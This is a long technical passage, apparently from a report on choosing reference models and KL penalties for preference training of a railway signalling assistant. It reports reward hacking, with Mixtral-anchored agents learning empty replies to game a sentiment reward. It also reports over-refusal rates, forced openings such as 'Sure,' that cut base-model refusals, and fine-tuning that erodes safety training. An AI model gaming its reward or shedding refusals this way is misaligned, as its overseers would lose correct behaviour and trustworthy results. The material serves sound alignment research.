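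With the Mistral checkpoint, the control without a reference scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO. The control's answers averaged 745 tokens, about twice the length of DPO's. A second control, in which the reference gave the probability of the answer without seeing the question, scored 13.63. The reference seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model from writing overly long answers, since the model without one learned a weaker distinction between good and bad places to stop.

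Practical methods without a reference put some other restraint in its place. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines the preference loss with ordinary imitation of the better answers. SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses the loss

−E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ) ]

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens and γ is a lead that the better answer must reach. Dividing by length stops the model from gaining merely through longer or shorter answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives saved memory and computation as a further motive, since the trainer no longer has to load a second model.

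Whether ORPO and SimPO beat DPO depends heavily on tuning. ORPO scored 14.7 in a setting comparable to Liu and colleagues' own, above DPO at the customary β of 0.1 (14.03) but below DPO at β = 0.01. Pan and colleagues tuned both DPO and SimPO. SimPO won by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the two models they had fine-tuned from a base model, while DPO won by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two finished chat models. Pan and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the different results. The first pair learned from UltraFeedback, whose better and worse answers differ a lot in length, and the second from the models' own samples, which differ less in length. They also report that training without a reference is less robust and more prone to forgetting.

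In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to keep the benefits of both approaches. They compared three references built on Llama 3 8B: a base model, an SFT model and a model already trained with SimPO. Stronger references ranked fewer UltraFeedback pairs wrongly, but even the SimPO model gave the worse answer the higher probability in about 45% of pairs, so a better reference can only partly solve the problem. Their method, HyPO, uses the reference's margin when it is positive and replaces it with zero when it is negative. For example, if β is 1, the reference's margin on a pair is −3 and the model's margin has improved to −1, DPO weights the pair at 0.12 even though the model still ranks it wrongly, while HyPO weights it at 0.73. Averaged over their benchmarks, HyPO improved on DPO by 41% in relative terms.

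Other papers recommend the opposite for the same pairs. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* proposes dropping the hardest and most ambiguous ones, because they can dominate the gradient when the reference is poorly aligned. Pan and colleagues' method gives low weight to pairs that conflict with its reference. Both make sense for general chat data, where a pair may well be mislabelled if every decent model disagrees with its label. In a field whose rules contradict common practice, the label may instead correctly reflect an exception in the rulebook. For the railway, HyPO looks like the better fit when the labels come from its own signalling engineers. It would be a poor fit for labels from a contractor who likes shortcuts, because it stops the reference from counteracting the contractor's wrong labels. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested either case on specialist data.

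### Choosing among SFT checkpoints

A team that keeps the default still has to choose a checkpoint, because SFT produces several. Teams usually choose the one with the lowest validation loss, meaning the one that gives the highest probability to example answers held back from training. *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese project on psychological support dialogue, chose its SFT models this way before running DPO.

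*Select Before Use* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) finds that the rule often picks a poor reference. SFT trains a model to imitate, whereas preference training needs a model that can tell better answers from worse ones. Suppose one checkpoint gives the right procedure for clearing a fault a log-probability of −100 and the shortcut −95, and another gives them −105 and −110. The first has the lower validation loss, because the loss is computed only on the right procedure, but only the second ranks the right procedure above the shortcut.

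Li and colleagues propose a score called RewardRank, which estimates, without any training, how well a candidate reference already agrees with the preference objective. On the Zephyr recipe, using it to select the checkpoint raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% over the baselines. This is a relative gain, for example from 10% to about 16.8%. The selected checkpoint was both the starting point and the reference, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from each role.

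Work on agents supports the narrower point that validation loss is a poor guide to ability. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the loss was lowest after the first pass through the data in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint that solved the most tasks always came from the third pass or later. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports more mixed results. The best checkpoint was at step 600, close to where the loss was lowest, for three versions of the training data, and at the final step, 1,396, for two. Neither paper tested the checkpoints as reference policies.

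Counting how often each candidate gives the better answer the higher probability is a simpler check than a new score. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) treats this share as a property of a fixed model, which one can estimate from a sample of trusted comparisons. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, enough for a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The railway could do the same with pairs its engineers have already marked, ideally correcting for length, and would only have to compute the probability of two texts per pair.

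The count helps identify which pairs a reference gets wrong, but it predicts the final result poorly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two starting checkpoints ranked nearly the same share of validation pairs correctly (43.5% and 43.9%). DPO with self-reference then more than doubled the first checkpoint's score but raised the second's by less than a quarter.

### The missing comparison in a new domain

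No published experiment seems to train one model for one new domain against a base, a chat and a domain-adapted reference with everything else fixed. The nearest work varies the starting model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) compares SFT from the original checkpoint with SFT after continued pretraining on texts from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. This isolates the value of a domain-adapted start, but SFT has no reference. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) runs DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, either directly from the base model or after SFT, to make it more or less repetitive or sycophantic. The reference is a copy of the starting model in each case, so both change together.

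A fair comparison would need a separate search for β with each reference. If Liu and colleagues had run everything at β = 0.01, Mistral-Instruct's advantage over self-reference would have been 0.9 points instead of 4. Three references, five values of β and three repetitions make 45 runs. Their runs took about nine hours each on eight graphics cards, so the full grid would take 17 days on one such machine. That is manageable for a research group but a lot for a railway that wants an assistant, so the railway will have to rely mostly on what it can measure on the candidate references themselves.

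### Tests before training

#### Sampling for coverage

The first thing to measure is how often each candidate already produces an acceptable answer. If the probability of one is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. To see at least one with 95% probability, the team needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

In the invented example of the interlocking fault, the domain-adapted reference gave the correct and safe procedure with probability .20, so 14 samples are very likely to include it at least once. The chat reference gave it with probability .009, so the same likelihood requires 332 samples. Estimating the probability takes more samples, because a relative error of roughly 20% requires about 25 successes. That means 125 samples from the domain-adapted model and about 2,800 from the chat model.

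The samples should be drawn at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. The penalty is computed on the model's full distribution, and the usual settings for a deployed chatbot would hide the rare answers the test is meant to find. Each question should also be sampled repeatedly, because an average success rate of 20% can mean that the model sometimes solves every kind of fault, or that it always solves one kind in five and never the others. The second case provides much less training signal for reinforcement learning.

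Cha and Cho ran this kind of check in their experiment with points in a plane. Before any training, samples from the broad model landed in the high-reward region substantially more often than samples from its distilled copy. A real team has no perfect scorer, so it needs an engineer to judge the samples or a trusted answer key to check them against. At 332 samples per question, this soon becomes the main expense.

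Sampling is a bad way to look for rare dangerous answers. The chat reference gave the unsafe procedure with probability .001, so the team would need 2,995 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once, yet training at β = 0.5 would raise that probability to 8%. It takes less work to write out the safe and unsafe procedures in several wordings each and compute their probabilities under the candidate reference. If the reward scores the two procedures equally, the ratio of their probabilities gives a rough forecast of the odds after training. A single wording can mislead, because a model may give a particular phrase a low probability and still give the action it describes a high one.

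#### Refusal tests written for the domain

General safety benchmarks contain few questions about signalling, so a model can pass them and still refuse many of an engineer's routine requests. The railway needs two test lists of its own. One has legitimate requests that sound alarming, such as how to simulate a train on an empty track section during a test. The other has requests that the assistant should decline, such as how to make a signal show clear from outside the control system. It helps to pair each request with one from the other list that shares most of its vocabulary, so that a model can't score well by reacting to words like "override".

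Each candidate then answers every prompt several times, and the engineers sort the answers into help, refusal, and help given only after asking for a safeguard. The third kind is often the correct reply under the rulebook, and an automatic refusal detector would probably miscount it. Even if a candidate complies with none of 300 independent harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 1%, and ruling out lower rates takes more prompts.

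If the results show that the reference refuses too much, a reward for useful answers can correct it, and the odds rule gives the β this requires. If the reference complies too readily, the preference data needs to include harmful requests, because a reward computed only on ordinary fault reports doesn't cover them.

#### A bias audit

The audit uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the engineer's name or a few non-native turns of phrase. For each prompt, the team computes the odds of a full procedure against a referral to a supervisor. Suppose a candidate reference gives 3:1 odds when the name is Peter and 1:1 when it is Fatima. To remove this difference, the reward would have to favour the full procedure by β × ln 3 more for Fatima than for Peter, which is 0.11 at β = 0.1.

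A reward model won't necessarily correct the reference's bias, and it may have its own. The team should therefore also run the prompts used to test the reference through the reward model. If both have the same bias, training will increase it, and more so when β is small.

#### Checking which model is loaded

These tests are useful only if the training software uses the same reference that was tested. Many teams train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. According to the model card for *dpo implicit reward*, a small public experiment, the library behind Hugging Face's DPO trainer can obtain its reference by switching the adapter off. If the SFT training is stored in that adapter, the reference is then the base model instead of the SFT model. The card's fix is to merge the SFT adapter into the weights before DPO. You can detect the mistake from the first loss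 value, which won't be ln 2 on every pair.

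## Anchoring to the base model

A base model has had no training as an assistant, which is the main argument both for and against using it as the reference. The railway's new model would stay close to a model that has learned from a very wide range of text and has none of the habits that a chat developer's training adds. But the base model also doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

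### What a base reference offers

The main reason to anchor to the base model is its coverage. Post-training concentrates probability on the kinds of answer that labelers liked, while a base model still gives some probability to most of what people write, including terse fault reports and depot shorthand. Plain sampling can understate this coverage. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the open base model Olmo-3-7B begin each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". With no change to its weights, the model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The effect depends on the model's training data, and they found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

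A base reference can also keep the new model from inheriting a chat developer's excessive caution. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. A base reference would save a lot of corrective training if the railway's chat model is near the top of that range, but would help little if it is near the bottom, because base models also sometimes refuse needlessly. Olmo-3-7B refused 5.5% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones.

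Post-training can introduce subtler biases too. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that language models tend to answer no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate in trouble, and also when asked whether to stay on the call. A base reference has no biases from post-training, but it does have those of its pretraining data.

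The drawback is that a base model continues a text instead of responding to it. When Wang and colleagues asked Olmo-3-7B how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and made it begin with "Okay,", it repeated the question as if it were the user. Anchoring an assistant to such a model penalizes it for always answering, but only slightly. If the base model gives a direct answer one time in ten, the penalty for always doing so is at most β × ln 10, which is 0.23 at β = 0.1. Habits that the reward doesn't measure, such as advising a restart first, as people do on the web, are harder to remove.

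### What base models do with harmful requests

Base models refuse more often than one might expect from models that only predict text. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. Newer measurements, including those in *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), vary widely.

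| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Olmo-3-7B | 56.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaMA | 47.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Ministral | 29.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6% | Yu and colleagues |
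| Pythia 12B | 13% | Kissane and colleagues |

The researchers used different requests and prompt formats, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Base models often ramble or repeat the question, so a model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily helped. Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses to 27.3% of the unsafe prompts. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that Yu and colleagues tested complied with 48%, 33% and 42% of requests, respectively.

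The most likely reason for the spread is pretraining data. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* points out that developers now filter this data for safety and sometimes add examples of safe behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular passages of safety reflection to the pretraining text and cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.89% to 1.01%. A base model may therefore already have had safety training, so the railway should check what the model's developer put into pretraining.

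The prompt matters about as much as the model. Kissane and colleagues raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100% by adding a standard introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of the refusals were inept. Wang and colleagues got similarly large changes by fixing the first few tokens of Olmo-3-7B's answers. Starting with "Sure," cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 17.7%. Starting with "I'm sorry" raised them to 99.4%, but the model then also refused 89.1% of the safe prompts. A blank line followed by "Okay", the opening that had helped with mathematics, produced 81.9% refusals and almost no harmful responses, while "Okay," without the blank line produced 38.3% refusals and 42.4% harmful responses. On two Qwen3 base models, the blank-line version lowered refusals instead.

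The penalty depends on the reference's probabilities for the exact prompt it receives, so the text around the engineer's question is part of the choice of reference. A team could get a more cautious reference from the same base weights by adding a description of a careful assistant to the prompt. It would need to test the wording on its own model, since the effects don't transfer reliably between models.

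The base model Olmo-3-7B refused harmful requests about twice as often as it helped with them, so its odds of refusal were about 2:1. A chat model that refuses 90% of the time and otherwise complies has odds of 9:1. By the odds rule, closing that gap at β = 0.1 would require the reward for refusing to be only about 0.15 higher than the reward for helping. But the 2:1 figure is an average, and the odds vary between requests. Olmo-3-7B refused a request for help with a massacre in all eight samples, and there must be other requests that it nearly always answers. Those would require a much larger difference in reward.

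Training that starts from the base model can damage the few refusals the model has, a risk that doesn't apply to a frozen reference. Yu and colleagues found a set of neurons, less than 1% of those they searched, that was enough to produce refusals. When they switched these neurons off, compliance on HarmBench rose to between 88% and 91%. Choosing a chat model instead doesn't guarantee safety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful prompts.

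### DPO on a pretrained model

DPO can go badly wrong when it starts from a base model. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar et al. (2024) compared SFT with DPO on two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7B, and on their instruction-tuned versions. They trained adapters for 700 steps on pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset with safety labels. The table shows the Mistral results for training on the harmlessness pairs. A classifier assigns the toxicity score, and higher is better.

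| Starting model | Training | Toxicity score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 1.86 | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | −3.70 | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SFT | 1.98 | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 3.52 | 13.0% |

Before this training, both models had toxicity scores of about 1.26. DPO on harmlessness pairs therefore made the pretrained model's output far more toxic, and DPO on helpfulness pairs made it even more toxic, with a score of −9.38. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't fall in either case, so a team that checked only exam scores would have missed the damage to the model's writing.

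Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can't represent the reward well enough for DPO, and they recommend SFT first. The prompt format may also have contributed. They put all prompts for the Mistral models into the template of the instruction-tuned version, which marks the user's turn with markers the pretrained model hadn't been trained to interpret. If the reference was a copy of the starting model, as is usual, its probabilities for both answers were also conditioned on those unfamiliar markers. The starting checkpoint and the reference changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the problem. The models are also old, and some newer base models have many instructions in their pretraining data. Still, the advice agrees with that of Rafailov and colleagues, and the railway needs only a short round of SFT to follow it.

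### Reinforcement learning from the base model without a penalty

Many teams now run reinforcement learning directly on a base model, often with β set to zero. Lambert gives the example of OLMo-2-7B, trained from its base version for about a million episodes with a reward from a program that checked the answers. The reward climbed steadily. The divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert considers healthy. Teams can set β to zero because an answer checker is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

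Recent recipes for training agents have also dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on zero. These teams worry more about drift between the model in training and the slightly older copy that generates its samples. Limiting that drift keeps individual updates small but does not limit the total distance from the starting model.

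When β is zero, there is no reference to choose, and the odds rule no longer applies. Every way of dividing probability among the top-scoring answers is optimal, so the outcome depends on the path training takes from its starting checkpoint. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to that checkpoint. The starting checkpoint therefore partly replaces the reference, but there is no β to control how close the model stays to it.

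Wang and colleagues show that the necessary change can be small. Given the same preceding text, base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning differed mainly in their predictions of the first two tokens. Training had raised the probability of the useful opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and of a similar opening from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. If nothing else had changed in Olmo-3-7B, the divergence would be about 0.68 nats (the unit of all the KL figures so far, which use natural logarithms). At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would have been 0.07 and made little difference.

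For the railway, a zero penalty is reasonable only if the reward covers everything that matters. A simulator could check that a procedure clears the fault, but it might miss an unsafe order of steps, and it wouldn't show which requests the model should refuse. Wang and colleagues didn't report refusals for the models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their results with fixed openings are a reason to measure refusals, because a reward that happened to favour "Sure," as an opening could remove most of a base model's refusals while moving it very little from the reference.

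The value of a KL penalty also depends on the reward model's errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, but training worked better without it when the reward model was pessimistic, meaning fine-tuned to avoid giving undeserved high scores. A team that can't build such a reward model still needs the penalty, and has to ask how well staying close to a base model protects against reward errors.

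### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that anchoring to the base model may give very little protection. They consider a trusted person, an imitator trained to predict what that person does, and an agent that maximises an imperfect reward while a KL limit keeps it close to the imitator. A pretrained language model is such an imitator, but it learned from millions of people, many of whom nobody would trust with a signalling system.

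The argument's first premise is that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give some probability to actions the person it imitates would never take, because it has never seen the person there and can't rule much out. The second is that a reward-seeking agent can make those actions common, and the KL divergence this adds depends only on the logarithm of how unlikely they were. The third is that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because a short program such as "find whatever raises the reward and do it" can describe them. The fourth is that an open-minded imitator prefers simple explanations, so it is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. The policies that exploit the reward best are therefore among those that the KL limit does least to prevent.

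A model can be close to the imitator without being close to the person. Suppose a signalling engineer never overrides a certain lock, but the imitator gives the override a probability of 1% because its training data included too few cases to exclude it. The divergence of the person from the imitator is −ln(0.99), about 0.01, so the imitation is excellent. If the trained model copies the imitator exactly, its penalty is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes overrides the lock. Training an imitator minimises the divergence of the person from the imitator, which mainly penalises the imitator for missing things the person does. It puts much less pressure on the imitator to exclude things the person doesn't do.

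#### The theorem on unprecedented events

The main theorem makes the argument precise for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits). For any hypothesis about how the engineer behaves, and any event that has never happened, such as the first fault on a new model of interlocking, one can write a second hypothesis in which the engineer behaves the same way until that event and then does whatever earns nearly the most reward. Its program is Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ.

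The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the event happens, so no earlier data can favour one over the other. When the event happens, the imitator still assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the reward-maximising behaviour. An agent that switches to that behaviour therefore incurs at most Δ bits of divergence, or about 0.69 × Δ nats, over the rest of its run. The extra length Δ covers a description of the reward, a description of the event, a number that encodes how much reward to aim for, and a constant for the search code.

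If Δ were 30 bits, the agent would add about 21 nats of divergence once, a penalty of 2.1 at β = 0.1. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant as small, consisting of the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. That code could easily take 1,000 bits, or 690 nats. Ordinary training computes the penalty separately for each conversation, so a chat assistant would add those 690 nats every time, and the theorem isn't much of a threat in that case. For an agent that works on one long task for months, adding 690 nats once could be negligible. The result is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for the railway's question-and-answer assistant.

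More data about the person helps very little, because the amount of data doesn't appear in the bound. It matters only indirectly: as the record grows, the simplest event that still hasn't happened takes longer to describe, so Δ rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data eventually outgrows it. It grows this slowly because very short descriptions can pick out very distant events. "The ten-billionth message" is only a few words long and remains unprecedented until it arrives, and a slightly longer phrase can name a vastly larger number. A new domain makes this worse, since the first question about an interlocking may be a simple event without precedent.

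#### The experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy.

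They first tried the usual fixed penalty but couldn't find a workable β. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or it never learned anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a KL budget, which they set to 10 or 20 nats per episode. They ran three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it learned much less than the others.

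The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation of empty turns fits many such replies into 256 tokens. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to get both sides to stay silent, and each later empty turn used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it was silent less consistently.

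In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues allowed longer conversations but kept the total divergence budget the same, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token had fallen. They advise practitioners to watch the total divergence, because the average can be low even when one high-divergence switch is followed by a long stretch of bad behaviour that adds little divergence.

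They also estimate how far the agent had moved from real teachers. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can routinely do something that the reference does in about one in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model that imitates them, as in the example of the lock.

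### How well the premises hold

No language model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, and no computer could run one. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation as a description of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, which better models might approach. Mixtral did assign some probability to simple behaviour that must have been rare in its training data. But silence may have been likely under Mixtral simply because web text includes many transcripts with blank or missing turns.

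How much probability a real network gives a behaviour also seems to depend heavily on its training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining. The probability of "Okay" after the usual blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, so the KL divergence from the base model of always using it there rose from 1.9 nats to 14.5. "Chicken" became an effective way to start the model reasoning. The two words are equally simple, and only their frequency in the data had changed. This suggests that simplicity alone doesn't make a behaviour likely under the base model, though the experiment didn't test a truly new situation.

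The odds rule implies that a reward-seeker will exploit what the reference policy allows, provided that training finds the behaviour. The Mixtral agents could learn to stay silent gradually because each additional silence increased their reward, unlike a strategy that is rewarded only when it is complete.

The claim that high-reward policies are simple has the least support. "Do whatever maximises the reward" is a short instruction, but carrying it out may take an enormous amount of computation, which a network has to learn to do. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test the claim, because silence isn't simple for the reason the theory gives. Simple behaviour is also harmful only when the reward wrongly favours it. In the mathematics runs by Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning amplified a simple behaviour that they wanted, an opening that leads to careful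 reasoning.

The argument still applies when a chat model replaces the base model as the reference. Cohen and colleagues write as if every leading language model were anchored to a pure predictor, which was already inaccurate for InstructGPT, whose reference had been through SFT. But SFT also trains a model to imitate, in that case hired labelers, so the argument applies to it unchanged. Preference training goes beyond imitation and makes particular bad answers rarer, at least on prompts like those it covered. But the penalty is logarithmic, so even if the chat model gives a dangerous answer 100 times less often than the base model, using it as the reference raises the penalty for making that answer common by only 0.46 at β = 0.1.

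On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Cohen and colleagues' work doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, because if a situation is familiar enough to judge rewards in, it is probably familiar enough to know what normal behaviour looks like. Another replied that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it took steps they would never have thought of. A strict limit on unusual behaviour would then block some of the most valuable work. That drawback matters little for the railway, which wants its assistant to follow known procedures. A third reader compared the silent teacher to the tiny changes that make an image classifier fail, and wondered whether a penalty on summaries of a conversation, as well as on its tokens, would catch more strange conversations.

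### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps only the hypotheses that remain reasonably plausible. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. In a separate paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, so the trouble comes from rewarding an agent for exploiting an imitator's uncertainty.

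Suppose three hypotheses about the engineer remain. In an unfamiliar fault, they give "call the signaller" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. They give "restart" 0.1, 0.3 and 0, and "wait for a spare part" 0, 0 and 0.2. An ordinary imitator that weights the hypotheses equally gives the restart a probability of 13%, so an agent that always restarts incurs a penalty of about 2 nats. The cautious imitator calls the signaller with probability 0.7 and asks for help with probability 0.3. It gives the other two actions 0, so the penalty for any restart is infinite.

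The guarantee holds as long as the true description of the person is among the hypotheses the imitator retains, which is very likely if the threshold for retaining them is low enough. The cautious imitator then never gives an action more probability than the person would, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. Requests for help become rarer over time, since the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum even over an infinite run.

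Nobody can yet build such an imitator for language. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might share a blind spot. They also accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance. Neither objection rules out a modest version for the railway, whose assistant could refer a question to the existing duty engineer whenever a few candidate references disagree about it.

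### References that are too certain

A reference can also fail in the opposite way, by predicting too narrow a range of actions in situations missing from its training data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this in simulated robots, including a hand that opens a door. Their reference was a neural network trained to imitate expert movements. For each situation, it predicted an average movement, μ₀, and a spread around it, σ₀. The spread shrank almost to zero where the network had no data, when it should have grown.

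When both policies are normal distributions, the divergence of a trained policy with average μ and spread σ is

ln(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

If σ is 1 and the averages differ by 1, the divergence is 0.5 when σ₀ is also 1, but about 97 when σ₀ is 0.1. The gradient of the penalty also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀², so the penalty pulls hardest towards the reference in situations where the reference is unreliable. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable and led to worse policies. Setting a minimum value for σ₀ isn't enough, because the penalty still pulls the policy towards a bad average. They solved the problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and their method clearly outperformed the best existing ones on several difficult movement tasks.

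Language models choose among tokens, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but they can also be overconfident in the wrong next token. A base model's broad training makes this less likely than in a network trained on only a few demonstrations, but it can still happen when web text confidently states one answer and the railway's rulebook gives another. The two failures require opposite changes to β. A larger β increases the penalty for exploiting a reference that spreads probability over many answers, but it also ties the new model more closely to the errors of an overconfident reference. Before adjusting β, the railway can sample the base model repeatedly on faults that probably weren't in its training data. Many different answers suggest that the reference spreads its probability widely there, while the same wrong answer every time suggests overconfidence.

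## Anchoring to a general chat model

A chat model already answers questions, refuses most plainly harmful requests and writes in an even, readable style. A new model anchored to it incurs no penalty for doing the same, so the railway gets these habits without having to train for them, along with some needless refusals.

The drawback is that a chat model gives little probability to the field's own procedures and to conventions that differ from the model's. In the interlocking example, the two correct procedures had a combined probability of only 1%. The contract-revision system in *RCBSF* (2026) learned mostly from US contracts. For a contract under German law, it proposed a clause confirming "consideration" (something of value given in return for a promise), which US and English law require but German law doesn't. A chat model may also apply the wrong country's rules. *Which Institutional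 Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) shows that the language of a question affects which jurisdiction's rules the model applies, and that an answer based on the wrong jurisdiction can still be fluent and plausible.

### Narrow training and broad damage

Fine-tuning can undo a chat model's safety training even when the data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, 33 to 38% of attacks succeeded in three general safety tests. But in *MedRiskEval* (2025), the medically adapted MediPhi models still refused nearly all the unsafe prompts in XSTest, much like the model they came from.

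Emergent misalignment is a broader failure, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and the measured rates of misalignment change when a different judge scores the same answers. The effect also varies between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both of their runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

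The railway would be most at risk if the contractor who likes shortcuts wrote some of its training answers. Such answers look professional, and a quick review might miss their flaws.

### A penalty toward the original chat model

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether staying close to the original chat model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each contains about 6,000 answers that are harmful in ways a reader could easily miss. The training was SFT with an extra term:

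loss = imitation loss + λ · KL( trained model ‖ original chat model )

The weight λ works like β, except that it balances the penalty against an imitation loss instead of a reward. Here λ was 0.1, and the penalty was computed on the fine-tuning examples. The original model was both the starting checkpoint and the reference.

GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, each asked in three formats. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to these questions ("broad") and to held-out questions from the training field ("in-domain"). The in-domain share shows how much of the training material the model learned.

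| Training data | Broad, no penalty | Broad, with penalty | In-domain, no penalty | In-domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset. It also preserved the chat model's coherence. At most 2.25% of the answers to the unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with 11 to 23% without the penalty. But the model also learned 31 to 62% less of the training material. Here that material was harmful, so learning less of it was not a problem, but the penalty would also limit learning from good answers. The pattern was the same in a version of the model with 32 billion parameters.

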